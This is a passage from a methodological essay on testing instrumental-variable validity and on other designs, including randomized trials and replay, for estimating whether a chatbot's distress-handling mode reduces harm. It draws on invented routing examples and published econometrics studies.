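They also recommend using a cause of the instrument as a control, which researchers rarely do. For example, a company might compute a number from 0 to 99 from each account's ID and assign version B to accounts numbered 50 and above. Among version B's users, those numbered 55 and 95 should be equally likely to come to harm. If they are not, another team may have used the same numbers for its own experiment, which could also make A's users differ from B's. The cause must not affect harm except through the version assigned. A server's free capacity would be a poor control because it also affects how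 long users wait.

Outcomes from before assignment can reveal an imbalance between the routes, but not a channel that takes effect after assignment. For example, version B's tone may change later harm, but it can't affect users before version B answers them, so it won't create a difference in earlier harm between the routes. A company whose load balancer is perfectly random could therefore pass every such test and still have an invalid instrument.

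### Why a valid design can fail

Adjusting for covariates incorrectly can produce a false alarm. Suppose a company divides the day into three equally busy periods and sends 20%, 80% and 20% of requests to version B, at random within each period. The share of first messages that mention low mood is 30%, 20% and 30%. An analyst who numbers the periods 0, 1 and 2 and adjusts for a straight-line trend removes nothing, because neither the share sent to version B nor the share mentioning low mood has an overall slope. The analyst would still find low mood in 23% of version B's first messages and 29% of version A's. Adjusting for each period separately removes the difference.

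That rejection is still useful, because the same linear adjustment would bias the estimated effect of the intervention. With a negative control instrument, however, the usual regression assumes that harm depends linearly on the route and covariates. The effect estimate may not need that assumption, so a rejection may not mean the estimate is biased. Danieli and colleagues therefore recommend more flexible tests for these controls. The problem does not arise with two routes and no covariates.

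A rejection can also lead to a better instrument. One of the two re-examined studies used school admission lotteries, but its instrument combined the lottery result with the measured quality of the pupil's neighbourhood school. The neighbourhood school's quality was the control most strongly related to the instrument. Using the lottery result alone solved the problem, and the new, noisier estimates did not contradict the study's main conclusions.

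The treatment sometimes affects the negative control. Air pollution studies have used hospital admissions for non-respiratory conditions as a negative control, but pollution can affect those admissions too, because respiratory patients crowd the hospitals. Similarly, if a chatbot's special mode calls in human reviewers, they have less time for other conversations, so harms unrelated to distress may rise even though the instrument is valid.

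### Groups that the intervention never reaches

Messages that both versions treat alike can reveal channels that open after routing, as discussed earlier. Economists call checking such messages a zero-first-stage test, and it works in any group where the route doesn't affect the intervention.

*Beyond plausibly exogenous* (van Kippersluis and Rietveld, 2018) traces the history of testing an instrument in a group where it should not affect the treatment. A well-known study used men's quarter of birth as an instrument to estimate the effect of schooling on earnings, because compulsory schooling laws affected men differently depending on their birthday. Critics then examined men born in the nineteenth century, whom those laws had not affected, and found that their earnings also varied with quarter of birth. In a medical example from *Understanding the Assumptions Underlying Instrumental Variable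 Analyses*, researchers with a genetic instrument for malaria checked whether it predicted their outcomes in countries without malaria.

A chatbot company could use conversations in a language in which it has not yet launched the special mode. It must define the group by something fixed before routing. It cannot select conversations because they did not receive the intervention, since version B leaves fewer distressed users among them.

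Suppose, in the invented example, that the same load balancer also routes conversations in such a language, and that its users have the same risks as the others. None of them get the intervention, so the harm rate would be 1.10% on both routes if the instrument were valid. If version B's calmer tone lowers everyone's harm rate by 0.08 percentage points, the rate under B would be 1.02% instead. The company would need about 257,000 conversations per version in that language to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

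It could then subtract the direct effect from the main estimate. With the calmer tone, the Wald ratio is −0.8625. The direct effect contributes −0.08 ÷ 0.4 = −0.2 of this, so subtracting it gives the correct value of −0.6625. With 100,000 conversations per version in each group, the correction would raise the standard error from 0.10 to about 0.15.

Such corrections can overturn a result. Van Kippersluis and Rietveld reanalyse a study that used being Catholic as an instrument for attending a Catholic high school. The uncorrected estimate was that these schools raise the graduation rate by 25 percentage points. But Catholics were 3.6 points more likely to graduate even among pupils who were at public schools in eighth grade, almost none of whom went on to a Catholic high school. Being Catholic raised attendance at Catholic high schools by only 15 points overall, so this direct effect explained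 nearly the whole estimate. The corrected estimate was 1.2 points, with a standard error of 4.5.

The correction can be fragile, as the paper's second example shows. It uses having two boys first as an instrument to estimate how another child affects Dutch mothers' employment. In the group without a first stage, the direct effect was 0.1 points with a standard error of 0.8, so it could easily have been zero. Subtracting it still changed the estimated effect of another child from −2.9 to −4.9 points, because the correction divides the direct effect by the increase in the average number of children from having two boys first, which was only 0.065. The paper gives the corrected estimate a standard error of at most 2.1 points, but carrying the direct effect's full sampling error through the same division would add about 12.

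### Carrying the direct effect over to other users

The correction assumes that the direct effect is the same in both groups. Van Kippersluis and Rietveld call this assumption strong and impossible to test. They find it most plausible when the comparison group goes untreated for a reason other than choice. For example, a genetic instrument for prostate cancer cannot affect whether women get the disease. By the same reasoning, users of a language that lacks the special mode are a better comparison group than users who have switched the mode off, because people who switch it off may react differently to a chatbot's tone.

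Even the other language is an imperfect comparison. If version B's calmer tone appears mostly in English, it might lower harm by 0.08 points in English and by only 0.02 in the other language. The corrected estimate would then be −0.81, and most of the error would remain. Programming questions would be a worse comparison. If only 0.02% of those conversations are harmful, no change of tone could lower harm there by 0.08 points, so finding no difference would not rule out an effect of tone in other conversations.

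A group that never gets the intervention also can't reveal differences in the intervention itself. Imbens advises judging the exclusion restriction separately for people who would always get the treatment and people who never would, because the route may affect them differently. In the earlier invented example, where version B gave stronger handling to users who would receive the intervention on either route, the Wald ratio was also −0.86, but the language without the mode would show no difference between the versions. To detect such a difference, the company would need a second group in which both versions always intervene, such as users whose first message states a plan to harm themselves.

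Many instruments have no such groups. *How Much Should We Trust Instrumental Variable Estimates in Political Science* (2023) recommends the test where possible but notes that it often isn't feasible once the data have been collected. The paper also replicated 70 analyses and found that in all but two, the instrument gave a larger estimate than a simple regression, typically about three times as large. Among the 58 non-experimental analyses, the gap was wider when the first stage was weaker. Direct effects magnified by a weak first stage would produce this pattern, though a tendency to publish only significant results could also contribute.

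### Harms that the intervention cannot change

A log may also contain negative control outcomes recorded after routing, which the version can affect but the intervention can't. These can expose channels that earlier outcomes miss. If the special mode deals only with distress, it should not change how often the chatbot gives the wrong dose of a medicine. If version B makes fewer such mistakes, it is probably more accurate in general, which could also affect the harm the company is studying. OpenAI's October 2025 update for distressed users would probably have failed this kind of test, because the new version was also better at avoiding disallowed answers about non-violent crime.

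Milder outcomes are easier to measure than serious harm. Suppose the special mode can't start before the second answer, and reviewers find 5% of first answers brusque under version A and 4% under version B. With 100,000 conversations on each route, this difference is about eleven standard errors, while a direct effect of 0.08 percentage points on harm would be less than two standard errors.

But this only shows that the versions differ in tone. To conclude that the instrument is invalid, the analyst must also know that brusque answers cause harm. The size of the difference in tone also doesn't show how large the direct effect is, because brusqueness is only a stand-in for whatever affects users. A company that already knows its versions differ in tone would learn little from the result. A serious harm other than the one the company is studying is a better control, because a difference in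 its rate shows that the versions differ enough to hurt people.

### Splitting the outcome in two

In *Split-Door Criterion*, Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2016) applied a related idea to web logs to study how many visits Amazon's recommendations cause, without using an instrument. Someone who looks at one novel by Jonathan Franzen may click on a recommendation for another, but might have searched for it anyway. The author's popularity is an unlogged cause of visits to both books.

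They split visits to the recommended product into clicks on the recommendation and direct visits, such as those from a search. For each pair of products, they tested whether daily visits to the first product's page were independent of direct visits to the second. When the two were independent, interest in the first product had varied without a matching change in demand for the second, so the share of the first product's visitors who clicked the recommendation measured the recommendation's effect.

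The method assumes connectedness, meaning that any unlogged cause of both visits to the first product and clicks on the recommendation also affects direct visits to the second product. Like Huber and Kueck's theorem, it also assumes that independence doesn't result from effects cancelling exactly. Because variables can appear independent by chance over a short period, Sharma and colleagues accept only periods with a high p-value and estimate what fraction of the accepted periods are mistakes.

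In nine months of browsing data, thousands of cases passed the test. Depending on the product category, 50–80% of the traffic credited to recommendations would have occurred anyway. The estimate depends on connectedness, which is plausible here because shoppers can search for a product as easily as click on it.

A similar analysis of harm would need two measures with the same unlogged causes, one that the intervention can change and one that it can't. A company might compare the daily share of a chatbot's conversations that get the special mode with harm in another of its products without that mode. If a frightening news story upsets people, both should rise. If the share rises because of a technical change to the trigger, harm in the other product should stay the same. The company could use those days to estimate the mode's effect on harm in the chatbot.

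Connectedness would be harder to defend here. Suppose the share rises because the company sends more traffic to version B. Version B's calmer tone would also lower harm in the chatbot but would not affect the other product, so the test would pass and the estimate would include the effect of the tone. The company would have to analyse each version separately. Harm is also rare. A day with 2,000 conversations in the other product might include about 16 harmful ones, give or take four by chance, and many days would therefore pass the test only because they contain too little data.

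### Comparing several routes

A company with several sources of random variation can use each as an instrument and compare the estimates. If every instrument is valid and the intervention affects everyone equally, the Wald ratios should differ only by chance. Over-identification tests check whether they do. The classic version, by the economist Denis Sargan, estimates one effect from all the instruments together, then tests whether any of them predicts the part of the outcome that this estimate doesn't explain.

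A rejection doesn't show which instrument is invalid. *Frameworks for estimating causal effects in observational settings* notes that the test assumes at least one instrument is valid, and that it has little power when the valid one is weak and the invalid ones are strong. Weak instruments can also cause false rejections. *Overidentification testing with weak instruments and heteroskedasticity* (2025) uses data from two earlier studies and finds that the standard test rejects too often when the instruments are weak and the outcome's random variation differs between groups. The Kleibergen–Paap test rejected about as often as it should. A harm label varies more where harm is more common, so the Kleibergen–Paap test is the better choice for a company.

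Agreement between instruments is weak evidence if they share a channel. Suppose, in the invented example, that a load balancer, a staged rollout and a routing fault each assign users to version A or B, and that version B has the calmer tone. All three would give −0.86 because they compare the same two versions. Their agreement would be some evidence that each assignment was close to random, since three different mechanisms would be unlikely to favour distressed users to the same extent, but it would be no evidence about whether the tone contributed to the estimate.

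Adding a third version may not help. Suppose version C intervenes for 20 percentage points more users than version A, half of version B's increase, and its tone lowers harm by 0.04 points, half of version B's effect. If the intervention lowers harm by 0.66 points for everyone, the ratios for B and C are −0.66 − 0.08 ÷ 0.4 and −0.66 − 0.04 ÷ 0.2, both equal to −0.86. This could easily happen if the same team makes each new version both calmer and quicker to intervene.

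*Testing the Validity of Instrumental Variable Sets in Causal Additive Models* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result. Its test extends the auxiliary-based independence test to several instruments by checking whether the remainder calculated with one instrument is independent of another, and vice versa. If each instrument's direct effect on the outcome is proportional to its effect on the treatment, valid instruments could have produced the same data, so no test of those data could detect that the instruments are invalid. The paper's algorithm always selects the set of instruments that agree best, so it would return an answer even if every candidate were invalid.

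Another approach estimates the effect with each instrument separately and accepts the estimate that the most instruments agree on. *Identification and Robust Inference for Multiple Treatments with Possibly Invalid Instruments* (2026) shows that if there is one treatment, and the direct effects and first stages are drawn independently from continuous distributions, no two invalid instruments give the same wrong estimate. Two valid instruments are then enough to identify the true effect. Model versions that share a tone break this assumption because their errors are not independent, and the most common estimate could be wrong.

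Valid instruments can also disagree. In the original invented example, the intervention lowers harm by 0.1 points for calm users and 1 point for distressed ones. Suppose version C has no direct effect on harm and gives the intervention to 40% of both groups. Compared with version A, it gives the intervention to another 30% of calm users and another 10% of distressed ones, so its Wald ratio is −0.325, about half of version B's −0.6625. With 200,000 conversations on each version, the difference would be about 2.7 standard errors, so an over-identification test would probably reject the hypothesis that both instruments are valid, even though they are.

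### Versions as judges

Economists face the same problem when they study courts that assign cases to judges at random. Some judges detain more defendants before trial than others, so the judge can serve as an instrument for measuring the effect of detention, but different judges affect different defendants. *Judging Judge Fixed Effects* (Frandsen, Lefgren and Leslie, 2023) developed a test of exclusion and monotonicity that allows effects to vary, and applied it to pretrial detention in New York.

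Under those two assumptions, judges who detain the same share of defendants must detain the same people, so their defendants must have the same average outcome. As the detention rate rises, the average outcome must follow a continuous curve whose slope stays within the range of possible effects of detention. If judges' average outcomes scatter around the curve more than chance would explain, that is evidence that at least one of the assumptions is false.

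The limit on the slope is useless for rare harm. With intervention rates of 20% and 60%, it allows harm to differ by up to 40 percentage points between versions. Comparing versions with equal intervention rates is more useful, but a company may have only two or three versions running at once, whereas a court may have dozens of judges. If the versions' rates all differ, a smooth curve can easily fit the points. A rejection could also mean that monotonicity failed. *On the falsification of instrumental variable models for heterogeneous treatment effects* (Miranda, 2026) derives conditions that can distinguish the two kinds of failure and extend to many instruments. With only two routes, though, those conditions already use all the information in the data, so data affected by version B's calmer tone would satisfy them, as they did the earlier inequalities.

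The company can learn more by changing the trigger without changing the rest of the version. In the invented example, it could lower version A's threshold for a random group of users until 60% of them get the intervention. If the intervention then reaches the same kinds of user as it does under version B, harm in this group would be 0.68%, compared with 0.60% under version B with its calmer tone. The intervention rates are equal, so the difference of 0.08 percentage points is the tone's direct effect. With about 156,000 conversations in each group, the company would have an 80% chance of detecting it.

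## What can be estimated when the instrument may be invalid?

As the first section explained, a company that assigned routes at random can estimate the effect of the route itself even if the exclusion restriction fails. That is enough to choose between versions if the mix of users stays the same and the extra load doesn't slow the service down. It is not enough to decide whether to keep the intervention. Suppose version B's other changes lowered everyone's harm by 0.5 points, while the intervention raised harm by 0.39 points among the users who get it only under B. The net effect of version B would be about −0.345 points, the same as when the intervention works and version B has the calmer tone. Version B would be the right one to deploy, but it would be safer with version A's threshold for intervening.

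### How large a direct effect would change the conclusion?

To draw conclusions about the intervention, the analyst has to assume something about the direct effect, but it need not be zero. *Plausibly Exogenous* (Conley, Hansen and Rossi, 2012) lets the analyst assume a range of values. For each value δ in the range, the analyst subtracts δ from the harm of everyone on version B and calculates the Wald ratio as before. In the original invented example, the ratio is (−0.265 − δ) ÷ 0.4. The intervals in the table assume 100,000 conversations on each route.

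| Assumed direct effect of version B | Effect of the intervention | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| −0.265 | 0 | −0.20 to +0.20 |
| −0.20 | −0.16 | −0.36 to +0.03 |
| −0.08 | −0.46 | −0.66 to −0.27 |
| 0 | −0.66 | −0.86 to −0.47 |
| +0.20 | −1.16 | −1.36 to −0.97 |

If the direct effect could be anywhere between −0.2 and +0.2 points, the intervention's effect on compliers is between about −1.16 and −0.16. To allow for chance, the analyst computes a confidence interval for each possible direct effect and takes the lowest and highest ends, −1.36 and +0.03. A hundred times as much data would reduce the width of this range only from 1.4 points to 1.04, because most of the width comes from the range assumed for the direct effect.

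The analyst can also replace the range for the direct effect with a probability distribution. If the direct effect is most likely near zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, the 95% interval is about −1.19 to −0.13. This interval is narrower because the distribution gives extreme values little probability, an assumption the analyst has to defend.

*Plausibly Exogenous Instruments in Probit Models* (2026) reports two tipping values for yes-or-no outcomes: the smallest direct effect at which the 95% interval first includes zero, and the smallest at which the estimate changes sign. In the invented example, the first is a reduction in harm of about 0.19 points, and the second is 0.265 points, or 28% of the harm under version A. A reader who thinks version B's tone could not plausibly prevent more than a quarter of all harm can accept that the intervention helps without agreeing on an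 exact figure.

These calculations still assume monotonicity, and that the direct effect is the same with and without the intervention. *Assessing Sensitivity to IV Exclusion and Exogeneity without First Stage Monotonicity* (Diegert, Masten and Poirier, 2026) drops both assumptions. One version of its method limits how much the chance of harm, with the intervention held fixed, can differ between routes. A limit of zero assumes the instrument is fully valid, and a limit of one imposes no restriction. The paper applies the method to a study that used weather as an instrument for the size of a film's opening-weekend audience. The study's conclusion that early audiences attract later ones held if the instrument was valid, but it was sensitive to fairly small violations of validity.

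When harm is rare, dropping these assumptions makes the bounds on the effect very wide. Even with a valid instrument, the invented log would be consistent with an average effect anywhere from −20.4 to +39.6 percentage points. With no assumption about the instrument, the range would be −40.2 to +59.8. The bounds are this wide because they allow for the possibility that everyone who went without the intervention would have come to harm with it. If the company could assume that at most 3% of any such unobserved group would come to harm, a valid instrument would narrow the range to −0.97 to +0.83, but the sign of the effect would still be unknown.

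### Expressing the violation as explained variation

An instrument may be invalid because the logs omit variables that the analyst would have to control for, which may be confounders or side effects of the route. In *An Omitted Variable Bias Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Instrumental Variables*, Cinelli and Hazlett calculate how much of the remaining variation in both the instrument and the outcome these variables would have to explain to change the conclusion. They call the smallest sufficient share the robustness value.

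The estimate is a ratio, so omitted variables can reduce it to zero only if they can reduce its numerator, the route's effect on harm, to zero. An analyst who only wants to know whether the intervention has any effect can therefore examine the numerator and ignore the first stage, which is the denominator. The first stage matters for the size of the estimate, because omitted variables that could reverse the first stage's sign could also make the ratio arbitrarily large.

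With 100,000 conversations on each route, the invented example has a robustness value of about 1.5%, meaning that variables explaining that share of the variation in both route and harm could reduce the estimate to zero. About 1.0% would be enough to make the estimate statistically non-significant. Reversing the first stage would take 36%.

Very little explains rare harm well, so 1.5% is harder to reach than it sounds. In this example, distress explains only about 0.5% of the variation in harm, so a confounder would have to explain three times as much. It would also have to be far more closely related to the route than distress is in the first section's imbalance, where 48% of version A's users and 52% of version B's are distressed, and distress explains only 0.16% of the variation in route. Cinelli and Hazlett recommend comparing confounders with known covariates in this way, and give formulas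 for the worst bias that could come from a variable that is, say, twice as strong as a logged one.

Cinelli and Hazlett's approach handles imbalances between users better than differences in tone. If every answer from version B is calmer, tone explains all the variation in route, and the shares of variation no longer help. Cinelli and Hazlett acknowledge that assuming a single direct effect, as Conley and colleagues do, may work well when that effect is the only source of bias.

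Sensitivity analysis is especially important for large logs. With a million observations, a result has to be at least 12 standard errors from zero to withstand omitted variables that explain 1% of the variation in both the instrument and the outcome. Yet researchers rarely do this analysis. Cinelli and Hazlett cite reviews that found a formal sensitivity analysis for unobserved variables in one of 27 papers using instruments in the *American Economic Review* in 2020, and in none of 34 such papers in two leading sociology journals over 18 years.

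*Quantifying Omitted Variable Bias in Nonlinear Instrumental Variable Estimators* (Yen, 2026) extends the approach to the local average treatment effect, using machine learning to adjust for many covariates. In a job-training experiment, Yen found that the estimated effect of the offer on participation was robust to omitted variables, while the estimated effect of the offer on the outcome was more sensitive to them. A routing log would probably show the same pattern, because version B changes the intervention rate far more visibly than it changes harm.

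### Where a defensible range could come from

The previous section described how to measure the direct effect among users whom the intervention never reaches. That estimate and its confidence interval can supply the range, widened somewhat because other users may react differently.

A company could also look at its past updates. If it tested earlier versions in randomized trials, the results for versions that didn't change the special mode show how much ordinary changes in tone and accuracy can affect harm. These results might understate version B's direct effect, since a team that made the chatbot quicker to intervene may also have worked harder than usual on its other answers to distressed users.

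Some people may find the direct effect easier to judge as a proportion. *Is being an only child harmful to psychological health?* (2020), a study of China's one-child policy, expresses the direct effect as a share of the instrument's total effect on the outcome. If a quarter of version B's total effect came from its tone, the estimated effect of the intervention would shrink by a quarter, from −0.66 to −0.50.

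Beliefs about an instrument's validity must also be consistent with other beliefs, as DiTraglia and García-Jimeno (2016) point out in *A Framework for Eliciting, Incorporating, and Disciplining Identification Beliefs in Linear Models*. In the invented example, harm within version A is 0.2125 points lower among users with the intervention than among those without it. If the company is confident that the intervention goes to people at greater risk, it must reduce their harm by more than 0.2125 points. If compliers also benefit by at least that much, the intervention accounts for at least 0.4 × 0.2125 = 0.085 points of the difference between routes. Version B's direct effect can then have lowered harm by at most 0.18 points, which is not enough to reverse the sign.

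In that case, the comparison within version A and the belief about who gets the mode already imply that the intervention helps, so the instrument only adds information about the size of the effect. The argument also gives no limit when version B's ordinary answers are worse than version A's.

The company should fix the range before seeing the results, wherever the range comes from. An analyst who already knows that the conclusion fails at 0.265 may easily persuade themselves that 0.25 is a generous limit.

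### Choosing a method after a test

The same danger arises when a test determines the method. A company might plan to use the ordinary comparison unless the doubly robust test rejects that harm is independent of the route given the intervention, in which case it would use the Wald ratio. In the original invented example, with 10,000 conversations on each route, the test would fail to detect the confounding about 60% of the time. The company would then report an effect of about −0.16 points, usually with a 95% interval that excludes the true average of −0.55. If the test rejected, the company would use the Wald ratio even though an invalid instrument could have caused the rejection.

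Masten and Poirier (2021), in *Salvaging Falsified Instrumental Variable Models*, propose a way to report results that doesn't depend on passing a test. Their method applies when several instruments give conflicting estimates, which means at least one assumption must be false. They find the smallest direct effects of the instruments on the outcome that would reconcile the estimates, which they call the falsification frontier. They then report the set of all treatment effects consistent with some point on that frontier, which they call the falsification adaptive set.

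If the treatment has the same effect on everyone, the adaptive set is simple to calculate. The analyst makes one estimate with each instrument, controlling for the other instruments, and reports the range from lowest to highest. In the previous section, comparing versions B and C with version A gave estimates of −0.66 and −0.325. To reconcile them, either version B must directly lower harm by 0.135 points, or version C must directly raise it by 0.0675 points, or each must have a smaller direct effect. The adaptive set runs from −0.66 to −0.325, so the intervention appears to help whichever explanation is right. In this example both instruments were valid and the estimates differed because the intervention helped some users more than others, but the range is still a fair summary of the disagreement.

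Masten and Poirier reanalysed a study of 66 American cities that used old railways, exploration routes and a 1947 highway plan as instruments for the effect of highways on exports. The original study estimated that 1% more highway in a city raises the weight of its exports by 0.39%. The adaptive set ran from 0.18% to 0.42%, or to 0.69% with more control variables. The effect remained positive, but its size was much less certain than the original study suggested.

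If the instruments agree, the set shrinks to the usual estimate. In a longer working paper of the same title, Masten and Poirier therefore conclude that researchers need no preliminary test and can always report the set. They also warn that the set is optimistic, because it assumes the smallest violation that fits the data. In the earlier example where versions B and C both had calmer tones, the two estimates agreed at −0.86, so the set would be that single wrong number. Two versions provide only one instrument, so there is no second estimate to compare and the set is just the Wald ratio. The company then still has to assume a range for the direct effect.

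### Randomizing the intervention within a version

The company can avoid this problem by keeping users on one version and randomly deciding who gets the intervention. Tone, accuracy and speed are then the same in both groups, so only the intervention can cause a difference in harm. If some users leave the special mode, the random assignment can serve as an instrument for using it, and the exclusion restriction is far more believable than it is for a change of version.

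Such a trial also needs fewer conversations. Under version A in the invented example, 1.1% of users would come to harm without the intervention and 0.55% with it. At the 5% significance level, the trial needs about 4,200 conversations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this difference. Comparing routes can't reliably measure the effect if the instrument is invalid, however many conversations are included. Even with a valid instrument, the comparison needs about 18,000 conversations on each version, because switching versions changes the intervention for only 40% of users.

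The company could run the same trial within version B to learn whether the intervention works equally well there. Comparing the two groups without the intervention would also measure the direct effect of switching versions, although detecting the calmer tone's effect of 0.08 points would take far more conversations than either trial needs.

### The objection to withholding protection

The obvious objection is that the company would withhold a safety measure from people in distress, most of whom would not know they were in a trial. In the invented trial, about 840 of the 4,200 people assigned to no intervention would have received it under version A's normal rules. Six or seven of them would come to harm as a result. In the other group, about 3,360 people would receive protection that version A would not have given them, which would prevent about 17 harmful conversations. The trial would reduce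 harm overall, but it would increase the risk to the people who lost their protection.

A company that already runs both versions has a weak case for objecting on principle, because version A leaves 40% of its users without an intervention that version B would have given them, and the load balancer determines which users those are. Still, running two versions that the company considers adequate is different from switching off a measure for someone whose message has triggered it. Switching it off is much easier to justify if the company has real doubts about whether the measure helps, for instance because it suspects that a scripted mode makes some people feel dismissed.

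Several designs avoid the most serious part of the problem. The table gives the total number of conversations each design would need for an 80% chance of detecting the effect in the invented example.

| Design | Conversations | What it measures | Who loses protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomize everyone on version A | 8,500 | Average effect on all users | Some users who trigger the mode |
| Add the mode at random for users version A passes over | 12,000 | Effect of extending the mode | Nobody |
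| Randomize between the two versions' thresholds | 18,000 | Effect on borderline users | Nobody, if A's threshold is the current one |
| Compare the mode with a weaker measure | 28,000 | Difference between the measures | Users who get the weaker measure instead |

The second design never withholds anything, so it is the easiest to defend. It shows whether to extend the intervention, but gives no direct evidence about the users who already receive it.

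The third design assumes that the versions score messages the same way and differ only in their thresholds. The company would randomize only users whose scores fall between the two thresholds, about 7,000 of the 18,000. These are the compliers of the original analysis, and the company can now identify them because it knows their scores. Only one of the two versions would flag these users as needing the intervention, so uncertainty about its benefit is greatest for them. A narrower band around one threshold would put fewer people at risk, but recruiting enough users would take longer and the results would be less informative about anyone in severe distress.

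In the last design, everyone gets some protection. The table assumes that the mode lowers harm by half and that the weaker measure, perhaps a helpline number added to the ordinary answer, lowers it by a quarter. The difference between the two measures is then half as large as the difference between the mode and nothing, so the trial needs more than three times as many conversations as the first design. It also can't show whether either measure is better than nothing.

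### A small experiment combined with replay

Jin and Syrgkanis consider three sources of data: a large log in which users chose their own models, a small experiment that assigns models at random, and a simulator that reruns a company's models on stored prompts to generate the answer each would give. They prove that the experiment and simulator together are enough to find each model's value, meaning the average outcome if everyone used that model. The log isn't necessary for this result and only reduces estimation error.

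The theorem assumes that a model affects the outcome only through its answer. This is a kind of exclusion restriction, but it is easier to believe than the one for routing, because tone is part of the answer. Delay and visible notices of a switch could still violate it. The theorem also needs five formal assumptions:

| Assumption | How it could fail for a chatbot |
|---|---|
| The experiment assigns models at random | Users switch back to their preferred model |
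| Replay produces the same kinds of answers as live use, and the experiment covers those kinds | The stored prompt lacks the user's files or memory |
| The same answer to the same user has the same outcome in the log, in the experiment and after deployment | Users react differently because they know they are in a trial |
| Given the prompt and the model, the user's unlogged state does not affect the answer | The exchange has more than one turn |
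| The experiment's prompts represent those of the target population | Distressed users decline to take part |

The argument has four steps. First, chance assigns the model in the experiment, and the model sees only the prompt. Among users with the same prompt, a user's unlogged state is therefore unrelated to the answer they get, and the average outcome for each prompt and answer is a fair score for that answer. Second, the same answer would have the same outcome elsewhere, so the score also applies outside the experiment. Third, replay shows which answers a model gives to a prompt, and averaging their scores gives the model's value on that prompt. Finally, averaging over prompts gives its overall value. In symbols,

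value of model a on prompt x = average of r(x, m) over the answers m that a gives to x,

where r(x, m) is the average outcome in the experiment when prompt x received answer m. Scores from the log would not work here, because its users chose their own models.

Jin and Syrgkanis compared six ways of estimating the scores, using 48 news articles summarised by 20 systems and a set of programming problems. The answers were real, but the researchers created the logs and experiments by resampling stored results. They measured regret, which is how much worse the recommended model is than the best one for each prompt.

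On the summaries, with 2,000 log records and 20 experimental labels, the experiment alone gave a regret of 0.0170, compared with 0.0128 for the best method that used the log. With 200 labels, the experiment alone was slightly better, at 0.0121 compared with 0.0128. Over 48 settings, a method that pooled both sources and used the experiment to set the log's weight had the best average rank. The log alone came second, so the simulated self-selection can't have done much damage in this benchmark, though real distress could do more.

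On the programming problems, the best method depended on how answers were scored, and methods that used the log's outcomes did better once the score gave enough weight to whether the code fixed the problem. When estimating each summariser's overall value, a doubly robust correction reduced the typical error of the log-only method from 0.048 to 0.039, but raised that of the experiment-only method from 0.084 to 0.161, because the correction relied on few labels. Jin and Syrgkanis conclude that choosing among the methods for real use would still require a live randomized trial.

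To apply the theorem to a safety intervention, a company could treat version B with the special mode and version B without it as two models. It would still have to withhold the mode from some users in the experiment to see the outcomes of the answers they get without it. The experiment also could not be very small. At the invented example's average rate of harm, 800 conversations would include only six or seven harmful ones, too few to learn which answers lead to harm.

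### Why replay fails in longer conversations

The fourth assumption limits the theorem to single exchanges. When a user sends a first message, their distress can influence the answer only through the text, which the company has stored. Each later message depends on both the user's state of mind and the answer they have just received. A brusque first answer might make a distressed user leave, while a calmer one might lead the same user to describe a plan to harm themselves. If the user received the brusque answer, the log doesn't contain what they would have written after the calmer one.

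Running version B on the third message of a conversation with version A shows only how B would reply to someone who had already received two answers from A. The company could have another model play the user, but it would have to assume that the model reacts as a distressed person would. This assumption is hard to check, particularly for harms such as emotional reliance on a chatbot, which can take weeks to develop.

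The theorem could still apply to a single answer. The company would randomize which version writes that answer, treat everything written before it as the prompt, and let the usual version handle the rest of the conversation. This would measure how that answer affects later harm. To measure the effect of using a version, or its special mode, throughout a conversation, the company has to randomize whole conversations, or whole accounts if the harm builds up over many conversations.
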